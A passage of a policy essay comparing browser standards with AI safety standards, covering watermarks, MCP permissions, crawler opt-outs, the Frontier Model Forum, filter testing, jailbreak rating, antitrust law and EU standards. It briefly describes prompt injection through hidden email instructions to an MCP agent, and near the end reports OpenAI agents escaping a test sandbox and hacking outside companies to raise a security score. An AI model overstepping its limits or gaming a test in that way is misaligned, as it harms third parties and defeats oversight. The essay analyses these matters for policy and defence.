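OpenAI said it would look for better ways to trace the origin of text, and in early 2024 it began attaching C2PA records to images. It also built a text watermark but did not release it. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that in an OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI gave other reasons for not releasing the watermark, including that people could defeat it by having another model reword the text, and that it might stigmatise non-native English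 speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

The survey shows why a lab might hesitate to be the first to add a watermark. The watermark mainly helps teachers and readers, while the lab risks losing customers who do not want their text identified as AI-generated. If every lab had to add one, those customers could not avoid it by switching to a large competitor. Meanwhile, commercial detectors have filled the gap OpenAI left in schools, and the best are far more accurate than OpenAI's classifier was.

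### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common set of messages through which an AI agent can use outside tools and data. An agent that can send email or delete files needs rules about permission, and MCP includes some of those rules.

Suppose the shop that sells the walking boots wants an agent to check its stock and write to customers. The stock database and the email service each run an MCP server, a program that lists what the agent can do there. The agent's app reads the list, the model picks a tool, and the server carries out the request. Without a shared protocol, five AI apps and 20 tools could need 100 separate connectors. With MCP, each app and tool needs only one connection to the protocol, for a total of 25.

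That saving explains much of MCP's growth. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google followed in April. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* adds that MCP grew quickly because it had been open from the start.

The safety rules came more slowly. In the original specification, Anthropic wrote that an app must get the user's consent before running a tool, but acknowledged that the protocol itself could not enforce this. It also left out any standard way for a server to check who was calling. That mattered less while most servers ran on the user's own computer, and more once companies put them on the internet. Later versions added the missing parts:

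| Version | Main changes to permission and authentication |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Told apps to obtain consent, but left authentication to each developer |
| March 2025 | Added an optional login scheme based on OAuth, which gives an app limited access without the user's password, and labels for tools that only read data or can destroy it |
| June 2025 | Separated the server that runs the tools from the service that handles logins, and made apps state which server an access token is for |
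| November 2025 | Let servers request further permissions as they need them, and gave unfamiliar apps a simpler way to identify themselves |

The June change responded to outside criticism. The March scheme required a company offering a tool to make its MCP server handle logins as well, although most companies already had a separate system for that. Naming the intended server in the token also closed a security gap that let a malicious server try the tokens it received on other servers.

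Rival labs had adopted MCP before developers settled these points, so its safety rules cannot be the reason it spread. Publishing the rules also did not ensure that people followed them. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 revealed their list of tools without requiring a login. The login scheme was still optional in the November version.

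Authentication can confirm that a request came from the shop's agent, but not that the agent is doing what the shop wants. If a customer's email contains hidden instructions to forward the customer list, the model may follow them, and its login to the email server will still be valid. The protocol's best defence is still to ask for the user's consent, but each app does this in its own way, and users may get used to approving requests without reading them.

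On 9 December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects. The aim was to give such technology a neutral home, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025). The Stack reported that eight companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over strategy, budget and the choice of new projects. The Agentic AI Foundation later announced 97 new members.

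The transfer gave MCP a new owner, a foundation whose board controls the money, but the existing maintainers, several of them Anthropic employees, kept control of the technical design. The change still benefited rivals, because Anthropic could no longer take the project back or change its terms to suit itself, but it gave nobody the power to make a careless company require logins.

### Signals to AI crawlers

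A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. Websites leave instructions for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt. The IETF, which also standardised HTTP/2, standardised the file's format in 2022. The newspaper in the walking boots example might want to appear in search results without having its articles used to train AI models. It can try to do this by naming crawlers one at a time. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for search, while Google reads instructions about AI under the name Google-Extended. The newspaper has to find all these names and keep its list up to date.

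The IETF set up a working group in January 2025 to write a common vocabulary. One of its two editors, Martin Thomson, had worked on Mozilla's analysis of Topics. The group seemed close to finishing after a meeting that July. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), an account from the other editor's organisation, reports that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus, with two issues outstanding.

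The final call for objections in September failed. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), several participants argued that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so refusing "AI" is a little like refusing a programming language. The practical difficulty was with search, because search companies use AI models throughout their systems and, according to IETF meeting notes, also train them. A newspaper that refused all AI training might therefore have accidentally removed itself from search results.

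The editors then proposed three purposes: training large general models, producing AI output for users, and search. This did not win agreement either. At a meeting in March 2026, one of the chairs reported that the group had removed many of the contentious terms and made little progress between meetings, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). The August draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, defined only two categories:

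- **AI model training** means using a page to change a model that generates text, images or other content.
- **Search** means selecting pages and directing users to them. The result has to link to the original and may show excerpts, but not summaries. Permission for search includes training models that only the search application uses.

This solves the search problem, but it doesn't cover cases where a chatbot answers a user's question from a newspaper's article and the user never visits the newspaper's site. The group was still arguing about those cases in the autumn.

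Other organisations had stopped waiting. Cloudflare, which runs part of the network behind many websites, began offering its customers a vocabulary of its own in September 2025, and Romm (2025), in *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*, submitted it to the IETF the following month. Then, on 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a design by Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer. In its simplest form, a site adds two lines to robots.txt:

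```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line of a robots.txt rule normally names a crawler, but here it names a use, and the second line disallows that use for the whole site. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* adds no new grammar to robots.txt, so many existing crawlers can read the instruction with little extra work. The newspaper could also refuse training on its articles but allow it on its press releases.

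Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no exact date, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. The companies will not all treat the signal the same way. Although the draft covers only training, Google will also keep sites that use the signal out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, so the newspaper cannot use it to refuse training and still appear in those answers.

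Microsoft is also retiring its older method. Sites that rely on it will lose their opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they add the new lines, leaving one month when both methods work. A small publisher that misses the news could unintentionally allow what it had refused. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to keep obeying its existing controls as well, which is safer.

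The design has no official status at the IETF. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks it may become the de facto standard anyway if enough websites use it. She also points out that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, could have included a matching signal for search and did not.

The AI preference signal is a request, like Do Not Track. Keller and Thomson write that preferences "are not a security mechanism". The IETF working group's charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training. A website can see that a crawler fetched a page if the crawler uses its real name, but it can't see what the crawler's owner did with the text afterwards.

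AI companies have better reasons to honor publishers' opt-out signals than advertisers had to honor Do Not Track. Those that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to respect machine-readable preferences, and EU copyright law lets publishers reserve their rights in that form. Publishers are also suing AI companies, and a visible opt-out is useful to the defendants. But a company outside these arrangements gets more training data by ignoring the signal, and its advantage grows as more websites use the signal.

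### Which resemble Topics, and which SPDY?

The adopters' reasons explain these outcomes better than the quality of the designs does.

| Mechanism | Who else has to act | What they gain | What enforces it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | Platforms and readers who check for the mark | Little money, some trust | EU law requires marking, but not this system | Google |
| C2PA records | AI companies and platforms | Little money, some trust | EU law for generators, and California law for platforms from 2027 | A coalition of companies |
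| OpenAI's classifier | Users, by treating its verdicts with care | A quick but unreliable hint | Nothing | OpenAI, until it withdrew the tool |
| MCP | AI apps and tool makers | Far fewer connectors to build | Each server can refuse a caller without a login | A foundation owns it, and the maintainers write it |
| Crawler signal | Websites and AI developers | Simpler rules for both, and some legal protection for developers | EU commitments, for companies that signed | Kelley's draft has no official status, and the IETF is still working on its own |

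MCP is the closest to SPDY, Google's faster way of loading pages. Each MCP adopter benefited immediately, rivals helped revise the design, and its inventor gave up ownership. MCP's login rules, however, take effort for server operators to implement and mostly protect other people. They may still spread with MCP if the main AI apps refuse to connect to servers without them. Browser makers did something similar with HTTP/2, SPDY's successor, which they supported only on encrypted connections even though the standard did not require encryption.

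As with Topics, the companies that have to act on content marks gain little, and the old option remains, since anyone can still post an unmarked picture. But while Google's rivals rejected Topics, they did not reject the idea of provenance records, and many joined the coalition behind them. The obstacle is therefore mostly indifference, which a law can overcome more easily than a dispute over whether the feature should exist.

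OpenAI's classifier has more in common with FLoC, the design Google dropped after a trial, although OpenAI ran its trial on the public. The crawler signal doesn't fit either model well. Like Topics, it comes from dominant companies that moved ahead of a standards body, but the main competitors agreed with one another first. Publishers have the most to lose, and they have no vote on what the four companies will count as training.

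## Which of the W3C's working conditions do AI standards bodies have?

No AI body has all eight conditions that helped browser makers work together at the W3C. The bodies with open drafts and a way to object mostly deal with web features, agent tools or company procedures. The Frontier Model Forum, whose work is closest to the leading labs' safeguards, admits only companies that build or deploy advanced models. None of these bodies has yet given two labs a common specification for a safeguard and a common test to pass.

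### The main candidates

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | Published output | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop or deploy frontier models | Staff consult the member companies | Technical reports and a scale for rating failures of safeguards | Finished reports, with a comment period on the scale |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, which send experts | A late draft needs two-thirds of participating countries in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Standards on AI vocabulary, risk and management | Late drafts, usually for a fee |
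| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies, with experts from companies and consumer groups | Consensus in committee, then a national vote | EN 18286, on quality management | Late drafts, usually for a fee |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government staff, and labs that volunteer their models | The agency decides | Guidance and some test reports | Draft guidance, which anyone can comment on |
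| Agentic AI Foundation | Paying companies, and non-profits without a vote | A board decides on money and strategy, and each project's maintainers decide on design | The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and other agent tools | Code, proposals and recorded committee meetings |
| W3C and IETF groups on AI | W3C members and community participants, and any individual at the IETF | Consensus | Drafts on AI in browsers and on crawler preferences | Drafts, minutes and most objections |

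Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). That excludes universities, publishers and most software companies. The Forum works on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. In March 2025 it also announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, which by February 2026 covered threats to their models and weaknesses in them.

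The Agentic AI Foundation, which owns MCP, is much easier to join. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports 146 members in February 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* reports later growth. But a member's influence depends on how much it pays. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, there can be up to eight Platinum members, who each pay at least $350,000 and get a guaranteed seat on the board. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and can nominate someone for a shared seat. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies join free but cannot vote. The foundation's Technical Committee, which reviews proposed new projects, consists of one representative from each Platinum member. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings.

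SC 42 is the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 is its European counterpart. Companies send experts to both, but only national bodies such as Germany's DIN can vote. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. JTC 21 writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. ANEC, a European consumer group, worked on the first of these from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

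Outsiders can read some of JTC 21's drafts if they pay. For example, iTeh Standards sells *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, as a download. At a January 2025 meeting recorded in a European Ombudsman case, the complainant's representatives questioned the Commission about the two organisations' transparency rules and the mix of experts on the committee.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It has no members and no consensus procedure. The W3C and IETF are the most open of the candidates, but their AI groups work on matters such as the Prompt API and signals to crawlers, not on a standard for a safeguard inside a model.

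### The eight conditions compared

The judgements in this table are inferences from each body's rules and output. SC 42 and JTC 21 share a column because they work in much the same way.

| Condition | Frontier Model Forum | SC 42 and JTC 21 | CAISI | Agentic AI Foundation | W3C and IETF AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent implementers | Partly: several labs build filters, but to no common specification | Partly: many companies can follow a standard, but it mostly covers procedures | No: it tests whatever each lab has built | Yes: rival AI apps support MCP | Partly: developers have built some drafts, but the main browsers disagree |
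| A shared interface that makes incompatibility costly | No: each lab's filter works alone | Weakly: customers and EU law reward compliance | No: its guidance is voluntary | Yes: an incompatible tool loses users | Yes: sites and crawlers have to understand each other |
| Public drafts and test suites | Partly: the public can comment on the rating scale, but there is no common filter test | Partly: outsiders often have to pay for drafts | Partly: draft guidance is public, but some tests are not | Yes: developers work on the code in public | Yes: drafts are public, and browser features have shared tests |
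| Published positions | No: members issue supportive statements | Weakly: national bodies vote, but labs publish no positions | No: labs can comment but need not take a position | Partly: developers argue in public, without formal company positions | Yes at the W3C, and participants' arguments are public at the IETF |
| Independent design review | Partly: outsiders can comment, but the Forum consults its members on changes | Partly: experts from many countries take part, and the Commission checks EU standards | Yes, for the models that labs submit | Partly: outside researchers find flaws, but no body like the TAG has to look | Yes: people outside the group review its drafts |
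| A procedure for objections | No: the comment process includes no appeal | Yes: national votes and appeals | No: the agency makes the decision | Partly: paying members have representatives | Yes: participants can object and appeal |
| Patent commitments | No: its rating scale comes with none | Yes, although licences may cost money | Not needed for testing | Partly: through open-source licences | Yes at the W3C, but the IETF mainly requires disclosure |
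| A neutral host | No: its members are the labs | Yes | Independent of the labs, but not of the US government | Yes, although the largest payers have guaranteed seats | Yes |

A shared interface, which AI standards bodies lack, is the hardest condition for them to create because it comes from how products work. Claude and ChatGPT can block different requests and both still work. A security company that uses both can switch models when one refuses a question the other answers. This gives the labs a reason to copy each other's most popular rules, which may be the loosest ones.

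Patents are less of an obstacle for AI safety standards than they were for the web. To build a good filter, a lab needs examples of dangerous requests and expert judgements about them more than it needs a patent licence. Competitors may keep this data secret for commercial as well as safety reasons, and a W3C-style patent promise would not require them to share it.

A neutral host is the easiest condition to copy. After Anthropic handed MCP over to a neutral foundation, it worked with OpenAI on an extension called MCP Apps, which lets a tool display charts and forms inside a conversation. The extension appeared on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the foundation began. Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board, credits its neutrality with making the collaboration possible, and reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Visual Studio Code and an agent called goose all support MCP Apps. But each company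 also gained from offering tools that worked elsewhere, and a safeguard gives them less reason to cooperate.

### What would it mean for two labs to pass the same test?

Before a web feature becomes a standard, the W3C wants evidence that separate versions of it work. The AI equivalent would be two labs each building a safeguard from the same written specification, and an outside organisation running the same test on both.

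For example, the specification for a filter meant to block requests for help breaking into computer systems could require it to stop at least 95% of dangerous requests and no more than 2% of legitimate ones. Without the second limit, a filter that blocked everything would pass.

A testing organisation writes 1,000 dangerous requests. It publishes 200, so that the labs can see what the specification means, and keeps 800 secret, so that nobody can train a filter to recognise them. Lab A builds a separate program that reads each request and answer. Lab B trains the model itself to refuse. The results might look like this:

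| | Stopped, of 200 public requests | Stopped, of 800 secret requests |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 194 (97%) | 776 (97%) |
| Lab B | 198 (99%) | 752 (94%) |

Lab B did better on the requests it had seen and worse on those it had not. The standard error of that five-point gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 200 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 800) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

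A gap more than four times that size is very unlikely to be luck. Lab A found the secret requests no harder than the public ones, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap either. Lab B has probably fitted its safeguard to the public examples, and a fully public test would have missed this.

It is less clear whether Lab B has failed. Its secret score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a filter that really stopped 95% could easily score 94%. The testing organisation would have to decide in advance how to treat close results, or narrow failures would lead to arguments.

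These numbers are invented, but partly secret tests exist. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a chatbot safety benchmark called AILuminate with a public sample of prompts and a much larger hidden set. If the tester sends the hidden prompts to a lab's own servers, the lab can record them. To keep them secret, the tester needs to run the model elsewhere, get an enforceable promise that the lab will not keep the prompts, or replace some of them every round.

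A bigger difference from browser tests is that attackers adapt. A browser either displays a button correctly or doesn't, and the button does not try again. Suppose a filter misses 3% of dangerous requests and an attacker rewords a request 50 times. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that recognises one wording may recognise similar ones. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. A good test would therefore also give experts the same time and tools to try to break each lab's safeguard.

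The experts would then need a common way to describe what they found. The Forum has begun work on this with a scale for jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, an assessor scores four things:

- how much capability the jailbreak adds
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
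- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. If the ratings agree, a report from one lab will mean roughly the same thing to another. But the scale does not set a standard that filters must meet, so a lab can use it faithfully and still have a weak filter.

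Two labs could also pass the same test and present different risks. A filter that misses 3% of harmful requests is more dangerous on a model that can plan a whole attack than on one that can only explain old techniques. The two versions also might not be independent. If both labs bought their filter from the same supplier, they would share its flaws, much as Chrome and Edge share bugs in Blink. A specification would need to state which model a result applies to and who built the filter.

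### How can outsiders review a safeguard with secrets?

Google could publish the design of Topics because the details were more useful to its critics than to any attacker. Publishing a misuse filter's training examples and settings would help critics, but also the people the filter is supposed to stop.

Cryptographers usually publish an encryption method so that anyone can try to break it, and keep only the key secret. A text watermark can work the same way. A filter has no such key, because its weaknesses are spread through a neural network, and a lab cannot fix them all as quickly as it could replace a stolen key.

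A confidential review could keep much of the value of a public one:

1. The lab publishes what the safeguard should prevent, which attackers it considers and how well it claims the safeguard works.
2. Someone other than the lab chooses the reviewers, who disclose any commercial ties and promise to keep dangerous details secret.
3. The reviewers get the filter, its test results and enough access to attack it.
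4. The lab repairs what it can, and the reviewers try again.
5. The reviewers publish the scope of their work, the number and severity of the failures, what the lab has repaired and what it refused to show them.
6. Labs with similar models receive the dangerous details privately, since the same technique may work against them.

The public would still have to trust the reviewers. Using two teams that don't communicate would provide some evidence of how thorough they were. Suppose one team finds 12 jailbreaks and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. Together they have found 16. A method that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives the likely total:

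12 × 10 / 6 = 20

About four more jailbreaks probably remain, though the true number is likely higher because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. If only one jailbreak had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 120, suggesting that most were still unfound. A lab could publish these figures without revealing the jailbreaks.

Parts of this arrangement already exist for AI. CAISI tests models before and after release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The British competition authority's monitoring trustee was a stronger example because Google could not end the trustee's role alone. Most AI reviewers need an invitation from the lab, which usually decides what they can see and may decide whether to invite them back.

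The TAG's review of Topics also suggests that confidential review cannot settle some questions. Some of the TAG's strongest objections concerned consent and the right baseline for comparison, and it needed no secret information to make them. A lab could keep a filter's weaknesses secret and still publish whom the filter may wrongly block, how a user can appeal and what data the lab keeps about refused requests.

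### What would a rival lab's objection contain?

AI labs have no public register of their positions on proposed standards, as browser makers do. When the Forum released its jailbreak scale, it published statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. All were supportive, so readers could not tell whether any member had reservations.

Suppose Lab A proposes that every lab send suspicious computer security requests to a weaker model. A useful objection from Lab B might contain the following:

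- **Version and position:** negative on version 1.2.
- **Evidence:** in a test with 2,000 requests from professional defenders, the rule diverted 180, or 9%, to the weaker model.
- **Harm:** those defenders would take longer to repair their systems, while attackers could use a downloadable model.
- **Baseline:** the comparison is with giving verified defenders full access, not with having no filter.
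- **Interest:** Lab B sells security services and would lose sales under the rule.
- **Intention:** Lab B will keep its present system for now.
- **What would change its view:** an exception for verified customers, or evidence that the rule diverts fewer than 2% of legitimate requests.

A government that read only Lab A's announcement would know how many attacks the rule had stopped. If it also read Lab B's objection, it could ask what drawbacks the rule had and whether the two labs had tested the same thing. Readers would know from Lab B's stated interest that it might be exaggerating.

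A lab has reasons not to publish such a statement. It may look bad for opposing a safety measure, and the evidence it gives may reveal something about its defences. It also takes a legal risk if it writes "we will adopt this rule if our competitors do", because that promise could be evidence of an agreement among competitors. A browser maker's published position, by contrast, mostly explains what it will do with its own browser.

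### What competition law allows

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions.

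*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their case from press reports and the companies' public statements, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

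Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and talking about safety is not a promise to slow down. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit is expensive, and the plaintiffs want three times their losses. A company's lawyers may well conclude that saying less is safer, which would make it harder to get companies to publish their positions.

US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety does not fit easily into that calculation. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

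The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, as amended in 2004, gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust claims. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a body's standards work. If the body notifies the authorities in time, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only actual losses, so the body would pay $100 million for a $100 million loss instead of $300 million. To qualify, a body needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The Forum's restricted membership would make it difficult to qualify, whereas a body with the W3C's working conditions would have a much better claim. The Act does not extend this protection to the companies taking part.

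Labs may find the Act's rules on joint research more useful, because those do protect participating companies. The rules cover experiments, testing methods and exchanging research information, so two labs that jointly wrote a secret test set could plausibly qualify. They would lose the protection if they also agreed not to release models that failed, because the Act excludes most agreements that restrict how a company distributes its own products. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict a company's other research, such as a shared 14-day wait before using a new model to develop the next. An excluded agreement is not automatically illegal, but the companies would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

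European law sets a similar limit. According to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, standards agreements were generally safe under earlier guidelines if anyone could take part, the procedure was transparent, compliance was voluntary and access to the standard was fair. The 2023 revision gives standards bodies more room to restrict participation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines*. A voluntary filter test fits these conditions better than a binding promise to withhold models.

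Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes further than the narrow waiver Amodei described. The administration called the bid "moat-digging". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already said, speaking personally, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate.

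Several antitrust specialists also doubt that the labs need an exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the exemption request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a panel of experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those it quoted rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, and one warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The quotations are few and anonymous, so they show the range of arguments better than the balance of opinion.

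That guidance is currently missing. The US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the Justice Department asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The authorities were still working on the replacement that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

In the meantime, a group of labs can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. This would suit a shared filter test, because the labs could explain exactly what they would exchange. But the letter does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the consumers who brought the September case.

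### Why Europe's AI standards came late

Even a body with open procedures and legal protection can take years to produce a standard. The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if it matches the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A high-risk AI system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*.

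| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requested the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force, with most high-risk duties due to apply from 2 August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up the work |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopted EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act |
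| 27 July 2026 | An amending law postponed the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gained its legal effect after the Commission cited it |

The first standard, EN 18286, arrived more than 14 months after the original deadline and needed another three months to gain legal effect, based on the 2026 dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then the EU had changed the law to give companies more time. The change, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied, according to the date in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

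The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards organisations' limited resources and an already tight timetable. JTC 21 also had to find consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. It could not simply adopt SC 42's standards, because parts of the AI Act had no counterpart in existing international work.

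CEN and CENELEC saved time by removing a chance to object. Normally a draft goes through an Enquiry, in which national bodies vote and comment, and then a Formal Vote on the revised text. Under the exceptional procedure, a draft that passes the Enquiry skips the Formal Vote. Comments from the Enquiry are held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Chromium's approvers made a similar choice when they let Google answer the TAG's questions about Topics after the launch. A written standard is in one way easier to correct later, because the committee can publish a new edition. But companies that have already reorganised their procedures around the first edition may have to redo that work.

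EN 18286 specifies how a provider of AI systems should run its quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). An auditor can use the standard to check whether a company has assigned responsibilities and keeps the right records. The standard does not specify how many dangerous requests a filter must stop, and a lab could not use it as a starting point for building the same filter as a competitor.

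## Should an AI lab wait for agreement before releasing a safety mechanism?

An AI lab has little reason to wait for agreement when a mechanism can protect people without anyone else's help, as a filter on the lab's own model can. Waiting makes more sense when other companies have to build on the mechanism, because they bear much of the burden if the lab later changes or drops it. The history of the Privacy Sandbox supports this distinction better than it supports a general rule that labs should wait for agreement.

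### The argument from precedent

The argument for such a rule runs like this:

1. Google released contested privacy features without the agreement of other browser makers.
2. The features failed and left distrust behind.
3. AI labs are in a relevantly similar position.
4. AI labs should therefore seek agreement before they release a safety mechanism.

Google made the final decision to ship Topics alone, over others' objections, but it consulted a good deal first. It had dropped FLoC after a trial, and it discussed Topics with the W3C's architecture group for 15 months before asking for permission to launch.

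The features also failed, but the argument holds only if they failed because of the lack of agreement. The adoption figures suggest that they failed mainly because Chrome kept cookies. Even if Apple and Mozilla had endorsed Protected Audience, AdCo, the advertising company in the walking boots example, would have had no reason to give up its cookie in Chrome. User-Agent Client Hints spread widely without support from Firefox or Safari, while Do Not Track failed even though a W3C group was writing a standard for it. Opposition was probably not the main cause, though it did some damage, since Google cited the other engines' lack of interest when it removed Topics.

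Much of the distrust predated the release and came from Google's advertising business. Google added to it by abandoning its plan to remove third-party cookies, but a company can just as easily abandon a plan that everyone has agreed to.

Like Google, AI labs have a conflict of interest, because they design the safeguards, judge whether those work and earn money from the products that the safeguards restrict. Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In other respects, the labs' position is quite different from Google's.

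Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't settle what a lab should do if agreement never comes. Google sought agreement and failed because Apple and Mozilla rejected the purpose of Topics. If a lab has to obtain agreement, any rival can block the release, including one that profits from weaker safeguards. If the lab only has to try, Google arguably met that requirement. The precedent therefore supports a duty to consult, which is much weaker than a duty to wait.

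### Where the comparison breaks down

No AI lab has a market share as large as Chrome's. When Google changes Chrome, websites have to respond. A lab that adds a filter to its model affects its own customers, who can go elsewhere. That gives rivals less to complain about, but the filter also protects fewer people.

Many AI safeguards don't change an interface that other companies share. If one lab trains its model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, no other company's software stops working. Watermarks, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and signals to crawlers are exceptions, and the comparison with browsers holds fairly well for them.

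A slow standard is less useful for AI than for the web because attackers adapt. A filter specification that took 18 months to negotiate would be designed for attacks that were already 18 months old. If every lab built its filter the same way, an attack that got past one might get past all of them. Labs can reduce both problems by agreeing on what a filter must achieve and letting each lab choose and update its own method.

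Google could not take back the interests that Topics had disclosed, and an AI system that helped someone cause an epidemic would do equally permanent and far worse damage. The risk of permanent harm is a reason to release a safeguard early only if the safeguard reduces that risk by itself. Labs often release a safeguard together with a more capable model and treat the safeguard as the reason the model is safe enough. In that case, waiting for outsiders to check the safeguard delays its protection but also delays the risks from the new model.

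An unsafe AI company can also harm people who never use its product. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Hugging Face could not protect itself by choosing another lab's model, the way someone who disliked Topics could switch to Firefox. Agreement therefore matters more among AI labs than it did among browser makers, but that is no reason for a careful lab to hold back its own protections while the others negotiate.

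### The case for acting alone

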